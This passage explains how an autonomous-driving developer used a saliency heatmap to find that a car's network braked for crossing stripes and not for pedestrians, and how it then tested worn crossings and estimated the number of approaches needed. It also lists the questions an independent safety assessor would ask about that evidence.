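| Use of the heatmap | Supports the step from painted to worn crossings | Stays in the record as the reason for the tests |

One strange map prompted the tests in the right-hand column. It was red over the crossing's stripes and blank over the pedestrian. Engineers recorded the concern that the car was braking for the stripes rather than the pedestrian, and tested this with 200 approaches to worn crossings with a pedestrian present. The car failed to yield in 170. The engineers then retrained the network and ran the 3,600 approaches in the table on the new version.

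The developer can justify the number 600. Suppose the limit is one failure to yield per million approaches, and worn crossings make up one approach in 50,000. A car that always failed at worn crossings would fail 20 times per million approaches overall. To keep these failures to a tenth of the limit, the car has to fail at fewer than one in 200 worn crossings, and about 600 approaches to them without a failure show that with 95% confidence. Showing that the car meets the overall limit by random sampling would take about three million approaches without a failure. The strange map therefore saved a great deal of testing on this condition, although the developer still needs evidence about all the others.

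An assessor of the heatmap version would ask:

- How often does this method put the red patch on the pedestrian when a network actually brakes for stripes?
- Who chose the 300 scenes and the method, and where are the strange maps that even a sound network would produce?
- Do any of the 300 scenes show a worn crossing? If not, the developer is reasoning from painted crossings to unpainted ones. Bloomfield and colleagues give reasoning from the specific to the general as an example of a known fallacy in safety arguments.
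- If the network does rely on people, how often does it still fail to stop for them?
- What would the maps have had to look like for the developer to drop the claim?

The assessor would ask more ordinary questions about the tests. One is whether the 600 approaches took place in simulation and, if so, whether the simulated paint wears away as real paint does, since a crossing with faint stripes might still trigger the braking when a freshly resurfaced one would not. The assessor would also ask whether any of the test scenes had been in the retraining data, and whether the survey of worn crossings covered the streets in the ODD. If worn crossings are ten times as common as the developer estimated, they could use up the whole limit, and the 600 approaches would no longer show that they use up only a tenth of it.

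The assessor would also ask which other doubts the maps raised and how the developer handled each. A developer who tested the stripes but ignored maps that were red over parked cars would leave a gap in the argument.

An independent assessor who mainly audits completeness and traceability can follow the second version from the recorded doubt to the tests and their results. If the saliency method later turns out to be unreliable, the 600 approaches still count as evidence, whereas the first version's claim about worn crossings would have no support.
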